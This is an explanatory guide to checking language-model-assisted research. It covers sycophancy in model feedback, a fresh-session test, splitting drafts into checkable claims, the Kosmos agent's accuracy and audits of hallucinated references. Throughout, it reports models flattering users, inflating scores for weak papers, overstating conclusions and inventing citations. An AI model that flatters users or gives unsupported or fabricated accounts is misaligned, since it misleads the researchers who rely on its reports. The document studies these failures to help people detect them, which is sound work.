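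The neutral instruction produced only one wrong conclusion in 120 replies, which is a good reason to start with it. If a researcher also requests a case for and a case against, and both reach the same conclusion, that conclusion probably depends mostly on the data rather than on how the request was worded. If they differ, the disagreement doesn't show which is right.

The results also count against the common advice to demand brutal criticism. An unprompted objection can be informative, but a model told to find fault will nearly always find some, so its criticism is little evidence of whether the work is good. A specific fault can still be worth checking.

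### Remove the owner and the history

Presenting an idea as someone else's seems to help a little. Dubois and colleagues found that changing "I believe" to "the user believes" reduced sycophancy slightly, but plainly telling the model not to be sycophantic reduced it more. The source named matters too. Attributing a wrong answer to an expert was the second most damaging wording in the trivia study, while attributing it to ChatGPT was less persuasive than attributing it to the other outside sources.

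The prompt also shouldn't present the work as the model's own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling identical material as the judge model's own raised its scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points on every quality measured, regardless of who had produced it. It seems best to call the work "the attached project" and not say who produced it.

Stored memories can reveal the owner anyway. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 people, who made 90 queries each on average. They compared the personal advice models gave with and without this background. Adding a memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

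Inappropriate agreement appears to depend more on information about a person than on the length of the conversation. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models and found that a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed a personality also raised it, even if the personality was someone else's, whereas a long stretch of analytical text slightly lowered it. But the earlier conversations were fixed texts, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a user spends weeks developing a theory with a model.

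### The fresh-session test

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* combines most of these precautions in a test that takes a few minutes:

1. Choose a leading model that has never discussed the idea. (In September 2025, the essay recommended GPT-5 Thinking or Claude Opus 4.1.) Open a new account if possible, and otherwise turn off memory, personalization and custom instructions.
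2. Decide how much weight the answer will carry before seeing it.
3. Attach a document with the key information about the idea and any evidence for it.
4. Ask for a critical scientific analysis of "the attached project", without saying whose it is. The essay's prompt requests a 200-word summary, then asks how valid and how novel the project is, whether it is science, art or something else, and whether the mathematics is correct.
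5. In the same prompt, say that some people do interesting research with language models and others are fooled into thinking they do, and ask which applies here. Tell the model to keep several hypotheses in mind, give each a probability, and finish with an email to the project's author.

People using the first step should check what their settings do, because a commenter who ran the test in a temporary ChatGPT window noticed that the chat could still access the account's saved memory.

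For the second step, the researcher could use the 50 settled claims about storms, where the model endorsed 22 of the 25 true ones and 15 of the 25 false ones. A researcher who starts with 50% confidence in the hypothesis should then move to 59% if the model endorses it and to 23% if the model rejects it, and should make the first update only if prepared to make the second.

The essay warns against showing a new model's critical answer to the model that helped develop the idea, because "if that LLM has fooled you, it will probably fool you again". This seems right, since the first model's conversation already contains the hypothesis, the user's hopes and many pages of supporting argument, much of which the model wrote itself. The user can ask the new model how to fix the problems it found, but the essay cautions that the new model may also start to go along with the user in a long discussion.

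Several commenters thought the test used the wrong questions. One argued that a project can be correct and new without mattering to anyone, and suggested asking which field would find it useful and how particular experts would respond. eggsyntax, who wrote the essay, agreed that importance matters but thought it too subjective for a short test. The commenter also suggested asking whether there is prior work instead of whether the idea is novel, because the novelty question too readily gets a yes from models.

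They also disagreed about whether to decide in advance how much weight to give the model's judgment. The commenter thought it better to engage with the model's actual criticisms, some of which might be wrong. Eggsyntax replied that people who have been fooled have usually had plenty of feedback on details and need a judgment of the whole. Without a prior commitment, Eggsyntax added, it is very easy to dismiss a judgment they don't like.

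The model's overall verdict depends on its reliability, so the researcher should decide beforehand how much weight to give it. But if the model says that an equation adds metres to seconds, the researcher can check the equation, and the model's reliability no longer matters.

Eggsyntax described the test's purpose as modest, which is to catch work that no scientist would accept, such as a formula that adds the number of seconds since the Big Bang to a level of "meaningness". In eggsyntax's experience, models still gave projects the benefit of the doubt under this prompt. The commenter replied that they might do so only for ideas that *sound* clever to lay people, and not for good ideas that sound foolish. If that is right, the test is weakest on polished nonsense, which is much of what it is meant to catch. (The essay's next step, testing predictions registered in advance, led to a separate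 argument about what counts as science.)

### How well the test sorts good ideas from bad

Nobody seems to have measured this for the test itself, but the comments include a few trials. One person submitted a self-described "crank-flavored" essay on ageing. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised it lavishly, GPT-5 Thinking was more critical, and Claude Opus 4.1 gave an assessment close to the person's own. Eggsyntax had also found Gemini too sycophantic under the prompt and planned to stop recommending that model. The choice of model matters, but we can't tell from one essay how often any of them is right.

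The closest systematic evidence comes from peer review. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two open-weight models review 165 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clear acceptances 6.8. Given only the text, the models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. A good score from either model was therefore almost no evidence that a paper was good.

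Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers. The models found 12.1% of them, or 22.2% when the prompt told them to cross-check the numbers and figures. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) reports a similar pattern in other open-weight models. The fresh-session test depends on the model recognising weak work, but these models scored papers 3 to 5 points higher than human reviewers did and made most of their mistakes on weak papers.

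Alharbi's experiment used Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, which are far behind today's best models. The task was also harder in one way, since even a rejected conference paper is usually more coherent than a theory of "meaningness". So these figures probably understate how well a current model would catch nonsense.

A newer model's written answer may be less reliable than its direct judgment. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 40 open questions from newly accepted papers. The model correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Building the answer from the model's direct judgment and separate checks of the cited papers raised this to 95%. Someone using the fresh-session prompt should therefore ask for a direct judgment on novelty as well as a written review, because the review may make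 a new idea sound old.

A researcher can also try the prompt on a few documents of known quality, such as a paper retracted over an error, an idea the researcher has abandoned, and a sound paper too recent to be in the model's training data. If the model praises all three, its praise for a new idea is very weak evidence that the idea is good.

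## How to split a draft into claims and sort them by what would check each one

A neutral prompt makes a useful reply more likely, but a paragraph in that reply can still be right in one clause and wrong in the next. To check the paragraph, a researcher first needs to list its separate claims and identify where an error in each would show up.

### The procedure

1. Break the text into single claims. Split a sentence wherever one part could be true and another false.
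2. Restore what each claim lost when it left its paragraph. Replace pronouns and phrases such as "the same effect" with what they refer to, and put back the place, period, group and measure. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, put restored words in square brackets, because they are a guess about what the writer meant.
3. Mark the claims that the researcher supplied, by looking through the prompt and the earlier conversation.
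4. Assign each of the other claims to a check that could expose an error in it.

A claim about what someone else found can be checked against a source, and a claim about what a dataset contains can be checked against the data. A claim that follows from stated figures or assumptions can be checked with a calculation or a proof. If nobody has yet made the observation that would check a claim, it is a prediction. Some sentences, like the earlier one about a "desert–storm axis", can't be checked at all.

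An *interpretive claim* is about what results mean together, beyond any single source or analysis. It often can't be checked as written, but a researcher can turn it into a prediction by working out what else it implies.

The researcher can also note the result of each check on the finished list. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that research agents should link each key claim to its evidence as they write.

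### An invented paragraph

Suppose the hail researcher asks the model to draft a paragraph for a paper. The paragraph below is invented, including the citation.

> Saharan dust makes hailstones larger. On the 180 hail days studied, the largest stones averaged 31 mm on dusty days and 24 mm on clear ones, reflecting the dust's role in starting ice early. That makes them more than twice as heavy. Kettering and Vance (2019) found the same in northern Spain. Adding dust to forecasts would therefore improve warnings of damaging hail. Dust is the hidden architect of the English hailstorm.

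| Claim | Who supplied it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Saharan dust makes hailstones larger [over England] | Researcher | This is the hypothesis, so the paragraph can't count as support for it |
| On dusty days [in the spreadsheet], the largest [reported] stone averaged 31 mm | Model | Data |
| On clear days [in the spreadsheet], the largest [reported] stone averaged 24 mm | Model | Data |
| [The difference] reflects dust starting ice early | Model, in an earlier reply | Prediction |
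| [A 31 mm stone] is more than twice as heavy [as a 24 mm stone] | Model | Calculation |
| Kettering and Vance (2019) found [larger hailstones on dusty days] in northern Spain | Model | Source |
| Adding dust to forecasts would improve warnings [of large hail in England] | Model | Prediction |
| Dust is the hidden architect of the English hailstorm | Model | None |

The sentence with the two averages contains an interpretive claim. The words after the last comma give a reason why the averages differ, which can't be checked from the averages alone. Someone who recomputes both averages and finds them correct might still mark the whole sentence as checked. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a similar sentence, in which John emphasizes the support he received from executives, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". John may have said that mentorship matters, or the writer may have added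 it. Words such as "reflecting", "highlighting" and "underscoring" after a comma are worth searching for in any draft.

The claim about weight is correct for two round stones of equal density, since (31/24)³ is about 2.2. But hailstones on dusty days didn't necessarily weigh twice as much on average, because the average weight also depends on how the sizes vary.

"The same" could mean that hail in Spain was larger on dusty days, that dust was the cause, or that the difference was about 7 mm. A real paper might support only the first, so the researcher needs to decide which claim the argument requires before opening the paper.

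The forecasting claim could be false even if the hypothesis is right. If temperature forecasts already identify the same days, adding dust would not improve the predictions.

### How splitting goes wrong

Taking a claim out of its paragraph can change what counts as evidence for it. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith argues for government regulation. If you list the claim only as "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker could find that Smith opposes health care regulation and mark the claim false, even though the original sentence was true.

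Numbers lose their context just as easily. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims by hand in 18 papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's own files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A check that only searched the files for the number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed values. An entry for "31 mm" therefore has to identify it as the mean size of the largest reported stone on days above a particular dust cutoff.

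A claim can also be broader than its evidence. *ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that writes a paper from a folder of results. The system first lists the claims that the data support, and a model later compares the paper's sentences with that list. The model approved "Wrong training labels can cost a linear classifier accuracy" because the list had a matching claim about logistic regression, the only linear classifier in the study. Without the list, the same model flagged the sentence.

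Nguyen and Bagci then had the system list what the study had not tested. Across five finished papers, the model caught four of five overreaching sentences, compared with three before. They wrote the new rules after seeing those five sentences, so the improvement may not carry over to other papers, but the idea is easy to copy. The hail spreadsheet records only the largest reported stone on each day, and only for days with hail. It can't show whether dust affects ordinary hailstones or makes hail more likely, so "makes hailstones larger" goes too far even apart from the question of cause.

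Causal words such as "because", "drives" and "therefore" need their own entries, since a result can be right even when its explanation is wrong. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, had coding agents try to rediscover a known way of telling particles apart in a physics simulation. In 4 of 20 runs with the main model, and 3 of 8 with two other models, the agent's result looked right, but the reasoning behind it broke down when conditions changed. One agent rejected a false hint in its instructions, then defended its chosen measurement with physics that its own data contradicted.

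Splitting can go too far as well. Metropolitansky and Larson note that someone could keep splitting a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York until they reached "California exists". Checking such claims wastes time, and counting them inflates accuracy figures. If two of a paragraph's eight claims are false, the paragraph is 75% accurate. Extracting eight more trivially true claims from the same paragraph raises that to 87.5%.

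Finer splitting doesn't reliably make automated checking more accurate, either. *AtomCite* (2026), which describes a system for checking citations to particular pages, reports that accuracy fell by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points when the system split claims further and required every part to pass. Small errors add up under that rule. If each check is right 95% of the time, a true claim in five parts passes all five only 77% of the time. In an older test, *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points.

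But leaving claims whole also causes problems. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) identifies a recurring error in which a checker approves a compound claim on evidence for only part of it. It seems best to split a claim only where its parts need different checks or could get different results.

Restoring too much context makes errors harder to locate. If every entry repeats most of the paragraph, a failed check no longer shows which part is wrong. *Molecular Facts* (2024) estimates that standard methods of restoring context cause this problem for about 6% of claims. If these cases occurred independently, an answer with 15 claims would have about a 60% chance of containing at least one.

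*The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses two safeguards that also work by hand. Every name, number, date, place, qualifier and modifier in the original must appear in an entry, with nothing added, and the checker then looks at each entry again with the full claim in view. A researcher can cross out each phrase of the draft once it is on the list. Any phrase that remains is either uncheckable or was left off the list by mistake.

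### Letting a model do the splitting

Models can list the claims in a draft, and they rarely misstate the text. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors examined 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and 13 made no sense without their context. In *Drift Inspector* (2026), three annotators checked 136 claims that a model had extracted from the abstracts of language-processing papers, and rated between 90.5% and 97.8% of them as good.

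Omissions are a bigger problem. Metropolitansky and Larson compared their method, Claimify, with three earlier ones on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, running all four on GPT-4o.

| Method | Extracted claims that follow from the text | Checkable content captured | Uncheckable content left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
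| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore almost never misstated the text but missed 44% of the checkable content. DnD missed only 8% but turned four-fifths of the uncheckable content into claims. For every method, about one claim in eight got a different verdict once Metropolitansky and Larson restored its full context. GPT-4o also made most of these judgments, although Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed samples by hand. Newer models probably do better, but a researcher should still check the list against the draft for missing claims.

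Sorting claims is harder than splitting them, even for people. For *AnalysisBank* (2026), annotators classified 277 claims from AI-written financial reports. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.25 on which claims offered a new insight and 0.49 on the easier question of which offered any analysis rather than a restated fact or a generic remark. Practice may help. Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators only had to decide whether a sentence contained a factual claim, and their agreement on a similar scale rose from 0.44 in the first practice round to 0.72 in the final one. When two readers disagree about a claim, it is safer to treat it as interpretive, because a claim filed under "data" may be accepted just because a number near it is correct.

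A researcher can also ask the model to sort its statements as it writes. In their test of literature reviews, Al Kalbani and colleagues told the tools to label each statement as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends finer distinctions, including one between the hypotheses that a paper's authors propose and the conclusions that the reviewing system draws. The format in *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) confines the model's interpretation to marked blocks. Labels like these make interpretive claims easier to find, but the model can get a label wrong. For example, it could easily label the whole hail sentence a direct finding because the sentence contains two averages.

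### Kosmos and the accuracy of each kind of claim

The evaluation of the research agent Kosmos gives the clearest evidence that accuracy depends on the kind of claim. Mitchener and colleagues sorted 102 statements from three Kosmos reports into data analysis, literature and interpretation. Expert scientists then judged each statement. They could read the report for context but didn't see the code or papers behind the statement.

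The experts had different instructions for each kind of statement. For a data statement, they ran their own analysis, and the statement passed if its central idea held up, even if the exact numbers differed. For a literature statement, they searched for papers themselves. Any obviously wrong part refuted the statement, but it could pass if some parts had support and others were unclear. For an interpretive statement, they were told to assume the report's context was correct and judge only whether the inference was reasonable given that context.

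The experts could at first answer "unsure". If they were unsure because a statement was badly formed, Mitchener and colleagues clarified it or added information, then asked for a definite answer.

| Kind of statement | Upheld | Share upheld | 95% interval | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% | 8 |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% | 5 |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% | 8 |
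| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% | 21 |

The paper gives only percentages for each kind, but these are the only counts that match the percentages and add up to 102. The intervals (calculated here by Wilson's method) treat the statements as independent. Since the statements all come from three reports, the real uncertainty is larger.

The 19 interpretive statements contained as many errors as the 55 data statements. If the two kinds were equally reliable, a difference in error rates at least this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. So the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

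In one of the refuted statements, Kosmos reported a strong negative correlation between a type of membrane fat and a compound called carnosine in mice. The expert found that the agent had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice, and that the correct correlation wasn't significant. Rerunning the analysis was enough to expose the error.

The other statement was an interpretation. Polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane fat in mice that had cooled down and 30.0% in mice kept warm. Kosmos interpreted this as a sign that the membranes were adapting to the cold. The expert objected that the control mice were in between, at 30.6%, and that such a small change might not affect how the membrane works. Recomputing the percentages would not have tested the interpretation, which could be unsupported even if they were all correct.

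Mitchener and colleagues think interpretation suffered because Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Evaluators also noticed that it makes overly strong claims.

The study is limited because Edison Scientific, which developed Kosmos, ran the evaluation and chose the three reports, which the paper calls representative. The figure for interpretation is also easy to misread because the experts assumed that the context was correct, so an interpretation could pass even if the results behind it were wrong. Suppose an interpretation depends on two data results, each with an 85.5% chance of being right. If the errors were independent, both results would be right 73% of the time, and only about 42% of such interpretations would be both reasonable and based on correct results.

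Edison Scientific announced Kosmos, the system Mitchener and colleagues built, with 79.4% as the accuracy of its "conclusions". That figure covers every kind of statement, including routine data results, so it depends on how many of each kind a report contains. At the same error rates, a report in which half the statements were interpretive would score about 71%. The 57.9% accuracy for interpretive statements is more relevant to a reader who cares mainly about conclusions. Outside researchers later tested three Kosmos findings in radiation biology and judged one well supported, one uncertain and one false.

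### Later evaluations

Nobody seems to have repeated the Kosmos evaluation, using the same three categories, on a newer agent. The closest equivalent is a hand audit that Nguyen and Bagci reported in November 2026. Two people checked five machine-learning papers, two written by ScientistCrew and three by a single Claude Code agent.

| What they checked | Items | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 618 | 1 |
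| Sentences with citations | 82 | 1 |
| References | 78 | 0 |
| Sentences making claims | 179 | 5 |

As with Kosmos, claims about what the results mean failed more often than numbers, but all the rates were much lower. Four of the papers described small experiments and the fifth drew on the notes for a published paper, so the agents had less room to go wrong than Kosmos had with an open-ended question. All five errors in the claim sentences were overreach, such as "Label noise hurts simple classifiers" in a paper that had tested only one simple classifier. Three were in ScientistCrew's papers, despite its many automated checks, and two were in the single agent's.

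*DataSTORM* (2026) reports one author's check of 50 numerical claims from 18 reports that an agent had written about large databases. The number matched the cited query result in 86% of cases and did not in 10%, and the author was unsure about the rest. None of the queries had retrieved clearly wrong evidence, so most of the errors must have arisen when the agent wrote the sentence. A researcher who reruns the code also has to compare its output with the sentence to catch such errors.

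## How to check that a cited work exists

Every claim the researcher has marked "source" should have a citation, and the first check is whether the cited work exists. A *hallucinated reference* is a citation to a work that doesn't exist. If the researcher can't find the work, there is no point in asking whether it supports the claim.

### The procedure

1. Resolve the identifier. Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the article's page. Medical papers often have a PubMed ID as well, and books have an ISBN.
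2. Compare the title, every author, the year and the venue (the journal, conference or publisher) with the record. An identifier that leads somewhere may still lead to a different work.
3. If there is no identifier, or the record doesn't match, search for the exact title in a second index, preferably one that gets its records from publishers, such as Crossref or PubMed.
4. If nothing turns up, mark the reference as unresolved until a person has looked for it.

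The second index matters because some fake works now have index entries. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a Google Scholar entry for *Distraction-based attack prompts*, supposedly a paper from a 2024 conference on language processing. No such paper exists, but at least two published papers cite it. Someone who searched only Google Scholar would conclude that it was real.

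A failed search can also mislead. One biomedical paper cites *Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID*, a title that no database contains. The real article's title is nearly twice as long and spells out "intellectual disabilities", so the citing author probably shortened it from memory.

A failed search proves more when the index is more complete. The contents pages of *Weather* for 2016 list every article, so checking them can rule out the invented Harmsworth and Delacroix reference. The Kettering and Vance reference in the draft paragraph gives only two surnames and a year. A failed search for it proves much less, because the search could miss a real hail report written in Spanish. Asking the model for the missing details won't show whether the report exists, since a model that invented the surnames can also invent a journal.

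An author can drop a citation just because nobody can find the work, but an editor needs to be fairly sure before accusing someone of fabrication.

### A real title with invented authors

Some hallucinated references pass most of these checks. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, found the following one in a published paper on computing education.

| Part of the reference | What it gives | Correct? |
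|---|---|---|
| Authors | David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox | No |
| Title | *Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be* | Yes |
| Venue | The 2023 SIGCSE conference | Yes |
| DOI | The code for the real paper | Yes |

The DOI works and a title search succeeds, so the error shows up only when you compare the cited authors with those listed on the paper. The three people cited are prominent in the field, which could easily reassure a reader who recognises them.

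Denny and colleagues confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. Thirteen were entirely invented. The other 17 combined a real title with false details, including at least one false author each, and seven of these also listed a correct author. Checking only titles would therefore have missed more than half of the 30 references.

Comparing author names also produces false alarms. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors didn't seem to match the publisher's records. The largest group, 229 references, was correct in the printed paper but garbled in the publisher's copy of the reference list. In one, "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar". It is worth opening the PDFs of both the citing paper and the cited one before calling a reference wrong.

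### Two large audits

In May 2026, two research teams each published an audit of about 2.5 million scientific papers. Both found a steep rise in references to works that don't exist, but their estimates of how many there are differ greatly.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references. Most came from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law), which are preprint servers where researchers post papers before peer review. The rest came from a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. A program searched for each title in two large indexes. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and repaired badly extracted titles, and the program searched Google Scholar for the remaining references.

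Any such search misses some real works, because of typing errors or because no index covers them. The share of unmatched titles was fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues used that level as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. This gives an estimate of the total but doesn't show which references are fake.

| Where the papers appeared | Estimated share of references hallucinated, August 2025 |
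|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% |
| SSRN | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% |

The estimate for all four in 2025 is 146,932 hallucinated references. The data end in August, so this figure assumes the trend continued for the rest of the year.

Fake references are spread thinly across papers. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with a few unmatched titles (up to 10% of their references) rose by 1.4 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. Finding that the first five references in a long list are real is therefore weak evidence that the rest are.

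Few hallucinated references are caught before publication. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, whose job isn't to audit reference lists. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

The other audit, *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and two colleagues, 2026), appeared as a letter in *The Lancet* and covers PubMed Central's open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026. A program looked up each reference's PubMed ID and compared the record with the reference as printed. Where the two didn't match, it applied a series of filters, including a language model that screened out shortened titles and similar slips, then searched four databases for the title.

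In a letter, Topaz and colleagues reported that a program had flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. The share of papers with at least one such reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers examined 500 entries without knowing how the program had classified them. Based on their results, the program's precision was 91%, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 references are not fabricated. The letter doesn't include an estimate of how many fabricated references the program missed.

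### Why the audits disagree

The two sets of figures look closer than they are because one counts references and the other mostly counts papers. The PubMed Central papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled have about 51 references each. If 0.27% are hallucinated, 10,000 papers contain

$$10{,}000\times51\times0.0027\approx1{,}400$$

hallucinated references. Topaz and colleagues report 56.9 per 10,000 papers in early 2026, about 24 times fewer, even though their figure is from several months later in a period of rapid growth.

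The most likely explanation is that Topaz and colleagues could check only references with a PubMed ID, which were 77% of the total. Authors rarely type these IDs themselves. According to a commenter on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, publishers or the archive probably add most of them later by matching each reference to a PubMed record. An invented title will usually have no match, so it gets no ID and the audit could not include it. If this is right, most of the fakes found in the audit were references that the matching software had given another paper's ID.

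The excluded references could account for the whole gap between the two audits. Topaz and colleagues left out about 11.5 references per paper, or 115,000 in 10,000 papers. The two audits would agree if about 1,340 of those (1.2%) were hallucinated. That seems plausible, because invented titles are most likely to end up among the excluded references.

Zhao and colleagues could also have overcounted hallucinated citations. If authors now cite more real works that the indexes don't cover, such as very recent preprints, the share of unmatched citations would rise without any hallucination. But that share rose in all four collections, which use different formats and cover different subjects. Within arXiv, it was also higher in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). This evidence is indirect, but it makes a change in citation habits an unlikely explanation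 for most of the rise.

The true figure for biomedical papers is therefore probably much closer to 1,400 than to 57. Both audits look for titles that don't exist, so neither counts a real title with invented authors. Zhao and colleagues consider such errors relatively minor, but 17 of the 30 cases that Denny and colleagues confirmed were of this kind. Some integrity researchers also object that counting fabrications misses the bigger problem of real papers that don't support the sentence citing them.

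Hand checks in other fields have found rates well above one paper in 277. Sakai and colleagues searched 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences for references that matched no database, then checked every suspicious paper by hand. They confirmed at least one hallucinated reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences, 3.7% of papers had at least one. Denny and colleagues found hallucinated references in 2.3% of the papers at the 2026 SIGCSE symposium. Computing researchers may well use language models more than medical researchers do, so these figures don't establish the biomedical rate, but they do show that papers with hallucinated references can pass peer review at a rate of several percent.

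### References straight from a model

A researcher should expect more fake references in a model's reply than in a published paper, which at least one author has had a chance to check. The number depends on whether the model searched for its sources or wrote them from memory. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references that models supplied were hallucinated. Many of those models are now old.

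Search makes invented references much less likely when software copies the reference from a database. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit. He concluded that these tools almost never invent a work, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify the citations. They do pass on errors from the index, such as a wrong date. Nguyen and Bagci checked 78 references in papers written by AI agents, and those were also all real.

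General chatbots with web search did worse in tests of their links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch followed the links that ten commercial systems gave in answer to 100 research questions (*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, 2026). Between 5% and 18% of the links were dead, depending on the system. The researchers then looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, where a copy would show that the page had once existed. They classed dead links with no archived copy as hallucinated, and these made up 3% to 13% of all links.

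Rao and colleagues report that research agents hallucinate links more often than chatbots with search, but they compared only two agents, and the result mostly reflects Gemini 2.5 Pro's. That agent had the highest hallucination rate, 13.3%, and gave about 113 links per question. OpenAI's agent hallucinated only 3.5% of its links, though 10.1% were dead.

They also call their hallucination rates lower bounds, which is doubtful because the archive doesn't save every page. A real page that it missed would count as hallucinated once it went offline.

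Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that tests a link and looks it up in the archive, then let them correct their answers. The share of links confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the same program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged.

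The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits. When Rao and colleagues opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked. A researcher who gets an error from a publisher's site should try again from a library connection before deciding that the article is fake. A working link shows only that some page exists, so the researcher should also check that the title and authors match the citation.

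### What a flag from an automatic checker is worth

Several free programs now read a reference list and flag entries they can't find. Even with a very accurate checker, most flags in a typical published paper would be false alarms, because so few of the references are fabricated.

Suppose one reference in 400 is fabricated, which is close to the estimate for PubMed Central, and a checker flags every fabricated reference but also 1% of real ones. Out of 40,000 references, it would flag all 100 fabricated ones and 399 of the 39,900 real ones. Only 100 of the 499 flagged references would be fabricated, so a flagged reference has about a 20% chance of being fabricated.

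A false alarm is also quite likely in any one paper. With 51 references, all real, the chance of at least one false flag is

$$1-0.99^{51}\approx40\%$$

An editor who rejected every paper with a flag would turn away two in five authors whose references were all real.

A flagged reference is much more likely to be fake when fakes are common. The checker flags 100% of fakes and 1% of real works, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 100. If a fifth of the references in a chatbot's reply are hallucinated, a flag raises the chance that a reference is fake from 20% to 96%.

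A second checker with the same error rates would also raise the chance for a published reference from 20% to 96%, provided its mistakes were unrelated to the first checker's, but in practice they are often related. If two checkers search the same indexes, both will flag the same obscure 1974 conference paper, and the second flag adds almost no evidence. A person who looks in a different place, such as a library catalogue, adds more.

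Real checkers have false-alarm rates well above 1%. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, a review published in July, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five checkers on 104 references they had verified by hand. Of these, 71 were correct and 33 had problems. The last column is calculated here from their counts.

| Tool | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Correct references flagged (of 71) | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
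|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 1.9 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 2.0 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 2.2 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 1.0 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 1.9 |

In this test, HalRef flagged correct references at the same rate as faulty ones, so its flags were no evidence that a reference was faulty. A flag from Hallucinator, the best tool by this measure, would raise the chance that a reference is faulty from one in 400 to about one in 180.

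The tools were more useful for clearing references. RefChecker passed 36, of which 35 were correct. Someone with a long list could run it first and look up only the references it flags. In this test, that would have cut the manual work by about a third and missed one problem.

The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from a single document. The 33 also included references to real works with wrong DOIs or similar mistakes. HalRef is designed for papers in one conference's format, and HalluCiteChecker searches only databases of computing and related preprints, so both may do better on the papers they were built for. Badalova and Mayr trace many of the tools' errors to badly extracted text and gaps in the databases, and conclude that a person should look up whatever the tools flag.

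A paper with more flagged references is also more likely to contain a hallucinated one. Sakai and colleagues confirmed a hallucinated reference in only 5% of papers where their program flagged one reference, 61% of those with four flags, and all ten of those with nine or more. A scanning error or an obscure source can easily produce one false flag but rarely produces several in the same list.

### Rules and penalties

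Preprint servers and computing conferences have the strictest rules. Most of them require a person to confirm a flag before they punish anyone.

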